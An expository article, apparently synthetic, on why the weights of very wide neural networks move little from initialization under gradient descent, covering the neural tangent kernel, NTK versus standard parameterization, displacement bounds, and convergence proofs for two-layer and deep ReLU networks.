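# Why the weights of very wide neural networks stay close to their initial values during gradient descent

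## Wide networks, gradient descent and what it means for weights to stay close

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. In a fully connected network, each neuron multiplies every output from the layer below by its own adjustable number (a weight), adds up the products and another adjustable number (a bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the number of neurons in each is the width, m. Training adjusts both weights and biases, so "the weights" usually means both.

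Training begins with random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs on N training examples are close to N target values. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a wide enough network can fit its training data while each weight moves by a vanishingly small amount. The trained weights can therefore look much like the random initial ones, even though their many tiny movements add up to a sizeable change in the output.

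How far the weights move depends on whether one looks at a single weight or at all of them together, and on the convention for where a factor of 1/√m appears. A statement such as "movement shrinks like 1/√m" means little unless both are specified.

### Gradient descent, followed through the outputs

Collect all the weights into one long vector $w$, the network's outputs on the N training inputs into a vector $f(w)$, and the targets into a vector $y$. (One output per example keeps the notation light.) The residual is the vector of errors, $r(w) = f(w) - y$, and the squared loss is $\tfrac12\|r(w)\|^2$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by stepping repeatedly against its gradient:

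$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, J(w_t)^\top r(w_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix whose i-th row holds the derivatives of the i-th training output with respect to every weight.

As a function of the outputs, the squared loss is a simple bowl. As a function of the weights it is nonconvex, and nothing guarantees in general that a method which only looks at the local slope will reach the bottom. So it helps to ask what a step does to the outputs. For a small step,

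$$r_{t+1} \approx r_t - \eta\, J_t J_t^\top r_t = (I - \eta K_t)\, r_t, \qquad K_t = J_t J_t^\top .$$

The N × N matrix $K$ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and k is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients, which measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example also shifts the output on the other. The eigenvectors of $K$ are patterns of error that shrink independently, at rates set by the eigenvalues. Every pattern shrinks if the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, but if it is zero, a small step cannot correct at least one of them at all. Theorists often use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the approximation above becomes the exact equation $dr/dt = -K_t r$ (with time rescaled to absorb the learning rate).

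*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) starts with ordinary least squares. Gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|Ax-b\|^2$ multiplies the residual by $I - \eta AA^\top$ at every step. However many unknowns $x$ has, only the small matrix $AA^\top$ affects how fast the residual falls. A neural network obeys the same algebra with $J$ in place of $A$, except that $J$, unlike $A$, changes as the weights move.

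Freezing the Jacobian at its initial value removes the difficulty by fiat. The result is the linearized model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its initial weights $w_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(w) = f(w_0) + J_0\,(w - w_0).$$

The linearized model is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the inputs, because each derivative in $J_0$ is a complicated function of the input. Its tangent kernel stays equal to $K_0$ throughout training. Training is called lazy when a real network behaves like its linearized model until the end of training. The kernel drift is the size of the difference between $K_t$ and $K_0$, and training is lazy when this drift stays small enough not to matter.

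### What Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the tangent kernel and proved two results about fully connected networks of any fixed depth as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. First, the kernel at initialization, which is random because the weights are, converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. Second, under gradient flow on the squared loss, the kernel stays at that limit over any fixed stretch of training time. The network's outputs then follow a linear differential equation, and whether they converge to the targets depends on whether the limiting kernel is positive definite. The paper proved that it is for inputs on a sphere and a non-polynomial activation function.

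Their proof also shows that the weights attached to any one hidden neuron, and that neuron's output, change by an amount of order 1/√m. Jacot and colleagues call it somewhat counterintuitive that hidden activations should stop changing, since hidden layers are usually thought to learn good representations of the data. They explain that the number of neurons grows as the individual changes shrink, so the changes still have a combined effect. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, take the same fact as a reason to doubt that this is the right infinite-width limit to study, since a network whose hidden activations do not change is not learning features.

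The 2018 theorem applies in the limit where the width of the first hidden layer goes to infinity, then the second, and so on, so it gives no guarantee for a network with, say, 1,000 neurons in every layer. The result that the kernel stays constant during training also assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative. This excludes the ReLU, although the paper suggests that the assumption is only a convenience and uses ReLU networks in its experiments. In one of these experiments, the kernel visibly grew over 200 training steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

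### Two ways of writing the same network

If a neuron adds up m incoming signals of ordinary size, each multiplied by an independent random weight of variance 1, the sum has size about √m, so it grows with width. Preventing this growth requires a factor of 1/√m, which can go in either of two places.

In the standard parameterization, each weight has variance proportional to 1/m at initialization. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterization, each weight has variance 1 at initialization, and the network multiplies it by 1/√m before using it. If $v$ is a standard weight and $\omega$ the corresponding NTK weight, then $v = \omega/\sqrt m$, and the two networks compute the same functions.

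The two parameterizations train differently at the same learning rate. Since $v = \omega/\sqrt m$, the chain rule gives a derivative of the loss with respect to $\omega$ that is $1/\sqrt m$ times its derivative with respect to $v$. A gradient step on $\omega$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes $\omega$ by $\eta/\sqrt m$ times the $v$-gradient, which changes $v$ by $\eta/m$ times that gradient. So a learning rate of $\eta$ in the NTK parameterization corresponds to $\eta/m$ in the standard one. For this reason, the definition of each parameterization includes a learning rate, which is constant in width for NTK and proportional to $1/m$ for standard.

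Stability requires the same choice. In the standard parameterization, the matrix $JJ^\top$ grows in proportion to m, so once m is large enough, gradient descent overshoots unless the learning rate shrinks with width. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) gives the largest stable learning rate, which falls like 1/m in the standard parameterization and stays constant in the NTK parameterization. To keep the tangent kernel finite in the standard parameterization, Lee and colleagues divide it by m, which makes the kernels of the two parameterizations comparable.

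The exact translation is done layer by layer, and the factor is not 1/m everywhere, because the number of inputs to the first layer does not grow with width and biases carry no factor of 1/√m. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) points out that a single learning rate proportional to 1/m for the whole network leaves the first layer and the biases effectively untrained when m is large. According to *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020), neither scheme's learning rates at infinite width agree closely with the ones people typically use on finite networks.

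### One weight, all the weights, and the ratio

We can measure how far the weights move in three ways. The first is the movement of a single weight. The second is the displacement, the Euclidean length of $w_t - w_0$, which combines the movements of all the weights. The third is the relative displacement, which is the displacement divided by the length of the initial vector $w_0$. These quantities can behave quite differently as m grows, and we can see how in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

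Take m weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the output be

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j w_j ,$$

where each $a_j$ is +1 or −1 and never changes. There is one training example, with target $y$. This is a network with its input and its activation function stripped out, written in the NTK parameterization. The initial output is a normal random number with variance 1 at every width, because the m random terms largely cancel.

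The derivative of the output with respect to $w_j$ is $a_j/\sqrt m$. The tangent kernel is a single number, the sum of the squares of these derivatives, which is m × 1/m = 1. Starting from a residual $r$, gradient descent multiplies the residual by $1-\eta$ at each step, and any learning rate between 0 and 2 brings it to zero. Adding up all the steps, weight j moves by $-r\,a_j/\sqrt m$ in total. So every weight moves a distance |r|/√m, and the displacement is

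$$\sqrt{m \cdot \frac{r^2}{m}} = |r| .$$

The initial vector has length about √m, since it has m entries of typical size 1. The relative displacement is therefore about |r|/√m.

Movements of size |r|/√m can affect the output as much as the initial weights, which are √m times larger, because the contributions of the movements all have the same sign. The initial weights are independent of the $a_j$, so their contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, and m terms of size 1 add up to a sum of size √m. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction set by its own $a_j$, so all m contributions push the output the same way. If the same m movements had random signs, the output would change by only about |r|/√m.

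The total distance the weights move does not shrink as the network gets wider. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any change to the weights that shifts this output by |r| must have length at least |r|, whatever the training method. Extra width lets gradient descent spread the same total distance over more weights, so each weight moves less.

Now rewrite the model in the standard parameterization. Put $v_j = w_j/\sqrt m$, so that $f = \sum_j a_j v_j$ and each $v_j$ has variance 1/m. The derivatives are now $a_j$, the unnormalized kernel is m, and each step multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta m$. A learning rate of 0.01 fits the target in a single step when m = 100. When m = 10,000 the same learning rate multiplies the error by −99, and training explodes. With a learning rate proportional to 1/m all is well again, and each weight moves |r|/m. The displacement is |r|/√m and the initial length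 is about 1. For a residual of size 1 the numbers are these:

| | NTK, m = 100 | NTK, m = 10,000 | Standard, m = 100 | Standard, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical initial size of a weight | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Length of initial vector (about) | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Displacement | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Relative displacement (about) | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

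For the same model trained in the same way, the displacement either does not depend on width or shrinks like 1/√m, depending on the parameterization. The relative displacement is the same in both parameterizations. The absolute displacement also differs between them in real networks. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) identifies the bound on Euclidean distance moved, together with the form of the maximum learning rate, as the main difference between the two parameterizations at infinite width.

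The example has m weights, whereas a deep network has about m² weights between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers. In the NTK parameterization, a deep network's initial weight vector therefore has length of order m rather than √m, so a displacement of fixed length is an even smaller fraction of it.

All of this also depends on the factor 1/√m. If the factor were 1/m, each weight in the example would have to move by |r| no matter how wide the model is. Scalings of this kind keep Simon and colleagues' feature-learning networks out of the lazy regime.

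### How far the linearized model moves

The ±1 example is a special case of a model in Jacot and colleagues' paper. The model multiplies each of P random functions by its own weight, adds the results and divides the sum by √P. Because the model is linear in its weights, its kernel cannot change, and we can calculate exactly how far the weights move. The same calculation applies to the linearized version of any network, with any number of training examples.

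Suppose $K_0$ is invertible and the learning rate is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K_0$. The residual of the linearized model after t steps is exactly $(I-\eta K_0)^t r_0$. Substituting this into the update rule gives the step that the weights take at time t:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta\, J_0^\top (I - \eta K_0)^t\, r_0 .$$

The steps form a geometric series of matrices, and $\eta\sum_t (I-\eta K_0)^t = K_0^{-1}$. The total movement is therefore

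$$w_\infty - w_0 = -J_0^\top K_0^{-1} r_0 .$$

To get its squared length, multiply the vector by its own transpose and use $J_0J_0^\top = K_0$:

$$\|w_\infty - w_0\|^2 = r_0^\top K_0^{-1} J_0 J_0^\top K_0^{-1} r_0 = r_0^\top K_0^{-1} r_0 .$$

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give this argument for a linear model that starts from zero, so the initial residual is minus the targets. They then treat the real network as a perturbation of the linear one. In the ±1 example, the formula gives the same displacements as before, |r| for $K_0 = 1$ and |r|/√m for the unnormalized standard kernel $K_0 = m$.

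Of all the weight vectors that fit the data exactly in the linearized model, this endpoint is the closest to $w_0$. Any other exact fit differs from $w_\infty$ by a vector that $J_0$ maps to zero. That vector is perpendicular to $J_0^\top K_0^{-1} r_0$, so by Pythagoras the other fit is further from $w_0$. A network with far more weights than examples has many exact fits, and gradient descent on the linearized model reaches the nearest one even though the loss has no term that penalizes distance from $w_0$.

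Width has almost dropped out of the formula. In the NTK parameterization $K_0$ approaches a fixed matrix as m grows, and the initial residual keeps roughly the same size, so the displacement settles at a value that depends mostly on the data. That value can be large. Write the formula in terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and unit eigenvectors $u_i$ of $K_0$:

$$\|w_\infty - w_0\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{(u_i^\top r_0)^2}{\lambda_i} \;\le\; \frac{\|r_0\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}} .$$

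Correcting error patterns with small eigenvalues requires the weights to move farther. Suppose the gradients for two training inputs each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.98. The kernel then has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. If both outputs are too high by 1, a displacement of about 1 corrects them. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the weights have to move a distance of 10, because the outputs must change in opposite directions even though their gradients are nearly the same. In Lee and colleagues' solution for gradient flow, each pattern's share of the displacement approaches its final value at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so stopping early mainly avoids the large displacements that small-eigenvalue patterns require.

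### The assumption underneath

All of this describes the linearized model. Applying the formula to the network itself assumes that the kernel barely changes, which is clearly false for some networks. One example is the smallest two-layer network, $f = uv$, when both weights start at 1 and the target is 4. The initial residual is −3 and the initial kernel is $u^2+v^2 = 2$, so the formula predicts a displacement of $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$. Under gradient flow, both weights rise together from 1 to 2, so the actual displacement is 1.41, and the kernel quadruples from 2 to 8.

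Widening the same network repairs the prediction. Let $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j u_jv_j$, with tangent kernel $K = \frac1m\sum_j (u_j^2+v_j^2)$. Differentiating both along the gradient flow gives $df/dt = -rK$ and $dK/dt = -4rf/m$. Dividing one by the other and integrating yields an exact relation between the kernel and the output:

$$K_t^2 = K_0^2 + \frac{4}{m}\left(f_t^2 - f_0^2\right).$$

If the kernel starts at 2 and the output rises from 1 to 4, as before, the kernel ends at about 2.14 when m = 100 and about 2.0015 when m = 10,000. At m = 10,000, the weights move very nearly as far in the linearized model as they do in the true network.

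Few networks have an exact relation like this, and a general argument has to deal with a circular dependency. The weights stay close to their initial values if the residual shrinks fast enough, the residual is guaranteed to shrink fast if the kernel's eigenvalues stay away from zero, and the eigenvalues are guaranteed to stay away from zero if the weights stay close. A proof therefore has to establish all three together at every step. Such proofs exist for two-layer ReLU networks and for deep networks with smooth activation functions.

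## A two-layer ReLU network trained on squared loss

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) resolved this circularity for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, gradient descent brings the squared loss to zero at an exponential rate while every neuron's weights stay close to their initial values. Unlike the training result of Jacot and colleagues, this theorem applies at finite width, for any length of training, and to ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

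### The network and its kernel

The network has m hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

The network uses the NTK parameterization. Neuron j has a vector of input weights $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$. The entries of $w_j$ start as independent normal random numbers with variance 1, and each $a_j$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only the $w_j$ change during training. Every input has length 1, and the targets are bounded.

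A neuron is active on an input $x_i$ if its pre-activation $w_j\cdot x_i$ is at least zero. In that case the derivative of the output with respect to $w_j$ is $a_jx_i/\sqrt m$, and otherwise it is zero. In the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, the signs $a_j$ cancel, which leaves

$$K_{ik} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_k}{m}\;\times\;\text{(number of neurons active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_k).$$

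The weights therefore affect the kernel only through the activation patterns, meaning which neurons are active on which inputs. If no neuron switches between active and inactive on any training input, the kernel does not change, however far the weights have moved.

As m grows, the fraction of neurons active on both inputs approaches the probability that a random weight vector has a positive inner product with each. For two inputs at an angle θ this probability is (π − θ)/2π, so the limiting kernel is

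$$K^\infty_{ik} = x_i\cdot x_k\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{ik}}{2\pi}.$$

Let $\lambda_0$ be its smallest eigenvalue. The theorem of Du and colleagues states that if m is at least a constant times $N^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, gradient flow satisfies

$$\|r(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|r(0)\|^2 \quad\text{for all } t.$$

With the same width and a learning rate η of order $\lambda_0/N^2$, ordinary gradient descent multiplies the squared residual by at most $1-\eta\lambda_0/2$ at every step.

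The theorem gives no guarantee if $\lambda_0$ is zero, but Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Since all inputs have length 1, this excludes only duplicates and exact opposites. If $\lambda_0$ were zero, some weighted sum of a neuron's gradients on the N inputs, with coefficients not all zero, would vanish for every weight vector. Because the ReLU's slope jumps at zero, the neuron's gradient on $x_i$ jumps when its weight vector crosses the plane of vectors perpendicular to $x_i$. If no two inputs are parallel, these planes all differ, so the plane for $x_i$ contains a point that lies on none of the others. Near that point, the gradient on $x_i$ jumps while the gradients on all other inputs are constant, so the sum can vanish on both sides of the plane only if the coefficient of $x_i$ is zero. The same argument applies to every other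 input, so all the coefficients must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that $\lambda_0$ is zero.

The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ can be positive but still small. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, the smaller eigenvalue of their 2 × 2 kernel is about θ/2π, or 0.0029 at one degree. Adding examples cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue, so if a data set contains two inputs one degree apart, the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ in the required width is at least 15 billion.

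### Which neurons can switch

Li and Liang (2018) observed before this theorem that most activation patterns survive training. In *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, they studied a two-layer ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss. They compared the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient" that always uses the activation patterns from initialization. If every step moves a neuron's weights by a bounded amount, a neuron can switch within a given number of steps only if one of its pre-activations started close to zero. Few neurons start that way, so the two gradients are exactly equal for most neurons.

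Du and colleagues use the same fact to bound the kernel drift. Suppose that every $w_j$ has moved by at most R. Because the inputs have length 1, every pre-activation has changed by at most R, so neuron j can have switched between active and inactive for $x_i$ only if its initial pre-activation was between −R and R. The initial pre-activation is a normal random number with variance 1, whose density never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The probability of a switch is therefore at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.8R. If R is 0.01, the expected share of neurons that could switch for any one input is at most about 0.8%.

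A switch on either $x_i$ or $x_k$ can change the entry $K_{ik}$ by at most 1/m. Averaged over the initial weights, the change in an entry is at most $4R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Du and colleagues add up all N² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|K - K_0\| \le \frac{4N^2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta}.$$

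This bound holds simultaneously for every set of weights within R of the initial ones, because the count includes every neuron that could switch. The trained weights depend on the initial ones, so a bound for one fixed set of weights would not apply to them.

The kernel at initialization also has to be close to its limit. A width of order $N^2\log(N/\delta)/\lambda_0^2$ makes its smallest eigenvalue at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$ with high probability. If the drift costs no more than another $\tfrac14\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue stays at or above $\lambda_0/2$. The last inequality guarantees this as long as no neuron moves farther than

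$$R = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta\lambda_0}{16N^2}.$$

### Why no neuron gets that far

Now suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel has stayed at or above $\lambda_0/2$ up to time t. Under gradient flow, the squared residual obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2 = -2\,r^\top K r \le -\lambda_0\|r\|^2,$$

which gives $\|r(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0t}\|r(0)\|^2$. Taking the square root halves the rate in the exponent: $\|r(t)\| \le e^{-\lambda_0t/2}\|r(0)\|$.

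The speed of neuron j is the length of a sum of N vectors, one per training example, each no longer than $|r_i|/\sqrt m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the speed is at most $\sqrt{N/m}\,\|r\|$. Integrating over time gives

$$\|w_j(t)-w_j(0)\| \le \sqrt{\frac Nm}\,\|r(0)\|\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda_0s/2}\,ds = \frac{2\sqrt N\,\|r(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

We write R′ for the right-hand side. The paper's lemma for gradient flow gives half of R′ because its proof applies the decay rate of the squared residual to the residual itself. Correcting this error changes the constant in the required width but not the powers of N, $\lambda_0$ or δ.

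The bound R′ was derived assuming a well-conditioned kernel, which is guaranteed only while the neurons stay within R of their initial values. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity by choosing m large enough that R′ < R and arguing by contradiction. Suppose some neuron eventually moves a distance R. Weights move continuously under gradient flow, so there is a first time at which this happens. Until then, every neuron is within R, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least $\lambda_0/2$ and the residual shrinks exponentially. But then no neuron can have moved farther than R′ by that time, which contradicts the assumption that one has moved R. Every neuron therefore stays within R throughout training.

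The width required by the theorem comes from the condition R′ < R. Since R′ falls like $1/\sqrt m$ and R does not depend on m, the condition holds once m exceeds a constant times $N^5\|r(0)\|^2/(\lambda_0^4\delta^2)$. Each initial output has mean zero and variance ½, so $\|r(0)\|^2$ is of order N on average. Applying Markov's inequality again bounds it by order N/δ, so the width required by the theorem is of order $N^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$. Substituting R′ for R in the bound on the kernel also shows that the kernel drift shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

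The exponential decay lets the theorem of Du and colleagues cover unlimited training time, because the weights' speeds add up to a finite distance. Li and Liang instead multiply a bound on each step by the number of steps, so the distance they allow for keeps growing. In their result, the required width increases with the accuracy wanted, and no finite width guarantees zero loss.

The proof for ordinary gradient descent needs one more estimate, because a neuron may switch on or off during a step. Du and colleagues separate the neurons that cannot switch while their weights stay within distance R of initialization from those that might, and treat the second group's effect on the outputs as a small error. They also extend the gradient-flow theorem to training both layers, which increases the required width by a logarithmic factor. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel,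 but this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot slow the decay of the loss.

### The width for a thousand examples

Du and colleagues tested their predictions on 1,000 random inputs, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with standard normal targets. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes $K^\infty$ close to $\tfrac14(I + XX^\top)$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. With as many examples as dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ is close to zero. So $\lambda_0$ is about ¼, not far below its largest possible value of ½.

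Even for such convenient data, $N^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$ is about 2.6 × 10²³ at a failure probability of 10%, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. The number is so large because the kernel bound requires each neuron to move no more than R ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹. With an initial residual of length about 39, the movement bound is R′ ≈ 9,800/√m, which falls below R only when the network has more than about 6 × 10²⁴ neurons.

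No computer could store a network that wide, so the experiment used networks many orders of magnitude narrower. They still behaved as the theorem predicts. Over 100 epochs of gradient descent with a fixed step size, the loss fell faster in wider networks. In these networks, a smaller percentage of neuron–input pairs had switched, and the largest distance any neuron's weight vector had moved was also smaller.

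Li and Liang had reported similar measurements. Their synthetic data had 1,000 training points in 1,000 dimensions, divided into ten classes of two clusters each. After 400 steps, fewer than 10% of the activation patterns had changed, and the relative displacement was below 0.1. The same trends were weaker on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits.

The required 10²⁴ neurons far exceed what fits on a computer, mostly because the proof uses worst-case estimates. The bound on a neuron's speed allows for all 1,000 errors pushing it in the same direction. In the linearized model, the displacement of all the neurons together is at most $\|r(0)\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, which is about 77 here. The root-mean-square movement per neuron is therefore at most about 77/√m, less than a hundredth of R′. The kernel bound is even looser, because it adds up the absolute changes in a million entries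 as though they all reinforced one another and replaces every inner product $x_i\cdot x_k$ by 1, although the typical size between different inputs is about 0.03. Du and colleagues chose the simplest inequalities to keep the proof clean and expected sharper ones to reduce the required width.

The guaranteed speed is similarly pessimistic. If the learning rate is $\lambda_0/N^2$, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in this example, the theorem guarantees only that the squared residual will shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) within about 32 million steps.

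### More switches, a smaller fraction

The counting argument allows the number of switches to grow with width, so it does not imply that a sufficiently wide network has none. If each neuron moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$, then the fraction of neurons close enough to the threshold to switch for a given input is also of order $1/\sqrt m$. Across all $m$ neurons, this allows about $\sqrt m$ switches.

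Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, measured both quantities in a simple case. They gave each hidden neuron a bias and trained only the biases, leaving the weights at their random initial values. The derivative of the output with respect to a bias depends on the input only through whether the neuron is active. Each entry of the tangent kernel is therefore a constant c times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs, and one neuron switching on or off changes it by at most c/m.

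Between switches, training is exactly a linear least-squares problem. When a bias crosses a threshold, the problem changes slightly and training continues on the new one. Chaudhari and Moura proved that over any fixed stretch of training time the number of switches per input is at most of order $\sqrt m$, and that their fraction and the kernel drift are at most of order $1/\sqrt m$. They then trained networks of four widths for 3,000 steps on 30 inputs from the unit sphere in five dimensions:

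| Width m | Switched neurons per training input | Fraction of neurons | Relative kernel drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% |

A network 64 times as wide had about seven times as many switches, but the fraction fell by a factor of about nine. The fitted exponents of $m$ were 0.48 for the number and −0.52 for the fraction, close to the predicted ½ and −½. The kernel drift fell faster than its bound, roughly as $m^{-0.75}$. Chaudhari and Moura point out that switches in opposite directions can cancel, and that a switch on one input affects a kernel entry only if the neuron is also active on the other input.

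They also compared each trained network with a least-squares model that keeps the initial activation patterns fixed. The difference between the two models' predictions on test inputs, as a fraction of how far the least-squares predictions had moved in training, fell from 17% at the smallest width to 1.5% at the largest. So training can be lazy even when some neurons change their activation patterns, as long as those neurons make up a small part of the kernel.

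### Reducing the required width

Later theorems make different assumptions about the data, the initial weights and which layers are trained, so the widths they require are hard to compare. Razborov's *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) put several of them into a common setting, with N random inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions and N at most a power of d. He included results by Song and Yang and by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi for training only the hidden weights, and a bound from Nguyen's *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Networks with Linear Widths* (2021) for training both layers.

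Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, reduced the width bound for training both layers to order $N^{1.25}$, independent of d, as long as d is between some small power of N and N. The table below leaves out constants and logarithms, so its numbers show how the bounds scale, not widths proved sufficient. "LeCun" means that each initial weight has variance one over the number of inputs to its neuron, as in the standard parameterization.

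| Result | Weights trained | Width of order | N = 1,000, d = 100 | N = d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | hidden | N⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| Song and Yang | hidden | N⁴/d² | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | hidden | N⁴/d³ | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| Nguyen | both, LeCun | larger of N² and Nd | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Razborov | hidden | larger of N and N⁴/d⁴ | 10⁴ | 10³ |
| Razborov | both, LeCun | larger of N and N²/d | 10⁴ | 10³ |
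| Polaczyk and Cyranka | both, LeCun | N^1.25 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

Polaczyk and Cyranka's bound is the lowest of these when d is small compared with N. Razborov's bound for training the hidden weights is lower once d exceeds about $N^{0.69}$, or roughly 115 dimensions for 1,000 examples. Polaczyk and Cyranka guarantee that a small enough step size exists but don't give an explicit one.

Razborov gets his improvement for the hidden weights by counting switches more carefully. The kernel can become badly conditioned if there are too many switches in total, or if a moderate number fall on the same few inputs. He bounds these two possibilities separately, whereas the original proof sums over all kernel entries without distinguishing them.

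Nguyen, like Polaczyk and Cyranka, avoids counting switches by using the part of the kernel that comes from training the output weights. This part consists of inner products between the hidden layer's outputs on different inputs. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its pre-activation does, so if the hidden weights move a little, the hidden outputs also move only a little, however many neurons switch. Polaczyk and Cyranka show that this part of the kernel alone stays well conditioned. This requires a width of at least N, because m neurons give the matrix of hidden outputs a rank of at most m.

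A width of N is enough if the hidden weights are not trained. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset via gradient descent* (2019) explains that the network is then a linear model on random features, and that gradient descent fits any N distinct training points. The hard part of proving these theorems is showing that gradient descent still fits the points when the hidden weights move.

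Gradient descent probably succeeds at widths well below these bounds. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that it may succeed until the number of hidden weights, md, is nearly as small as N. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that would be around ten neurons. But success at such small widths would not show that the weights stay close to their initial values, and Razborov describes the experiments as evidence of convergence well beyond the lazy regime.

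Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that gradient flow can reach zero loss on N training examples with high probability at a width of only order log N. Their result assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and that each output weight starts at least as large as its neuron's input weight vector. For 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 10%, their condition gives 37 neurons. Random inputs meet the requirement when their dimension d is at least of order N², or about a million in this example. The proof needs at least one neuron to stay active on each input, which is a much weaker condition than a nearly constant kernel. It works at any initial scale and does not show that the weights move only a little. A wide layer is therefore one way to guarantee that gradient descent fits the data,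 but fitting the data does not by itself imply lazy training.

### Deep ReLU networks

In a deep network, switches in one layer change the inputs to the next, which can cause more switches. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) showed in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that these additional switches remain limited in sufficiently wide networks. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with L hidden weight matrices, each m × m, in the standard parameterization. If every two inputs are at least φ apart and m exceeds a polynomial in N, L and 1/φ, gradient descent on the hidden weights brings the squared loss to zero at an exponential rate.

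Allen-Zhu and colleagues lower-bound the length of the loss gradient instead of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The two are closely related, since the squared loss $F = \tfrac12\|r\|^2$ satisfies $\|\nabla F\|^2 = r^\top K r$. They prove that $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is at least of order $(\varphi m/N^2)\,F$ everywhere in a ball around the initial weights. The loss therefore has no local minima or saddle points in the ball except where it is zero.

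A large gradient does not guarantee that a step will reduce the loss, because the loss might curve upwards before the step ends. Proofs usually handle this by assuming that the loss is smooth, which means that its tangent plane is wrong by at most a constant times the squared length of the step. A ReLU breaks this assumption. At a pre-activation of −0.01 its slope is zero, so the tangent predicts no change in the output. If the pre-activation rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.09, so the tangent's error is nearly as large as the step.

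Allen-Zhu and colleagues replace smoothness with a weaker property that they call semi-smoothness. With one output, it reads

$$F(W+W') \le F(W) + \langle\nabla F(W), W'\rangle + \text{poly}(L)\sqrt{Nm\log m}\;\|W'\|\sqrt{F(W)} + O(NL^2m)\,\|W'\|^2 .$$

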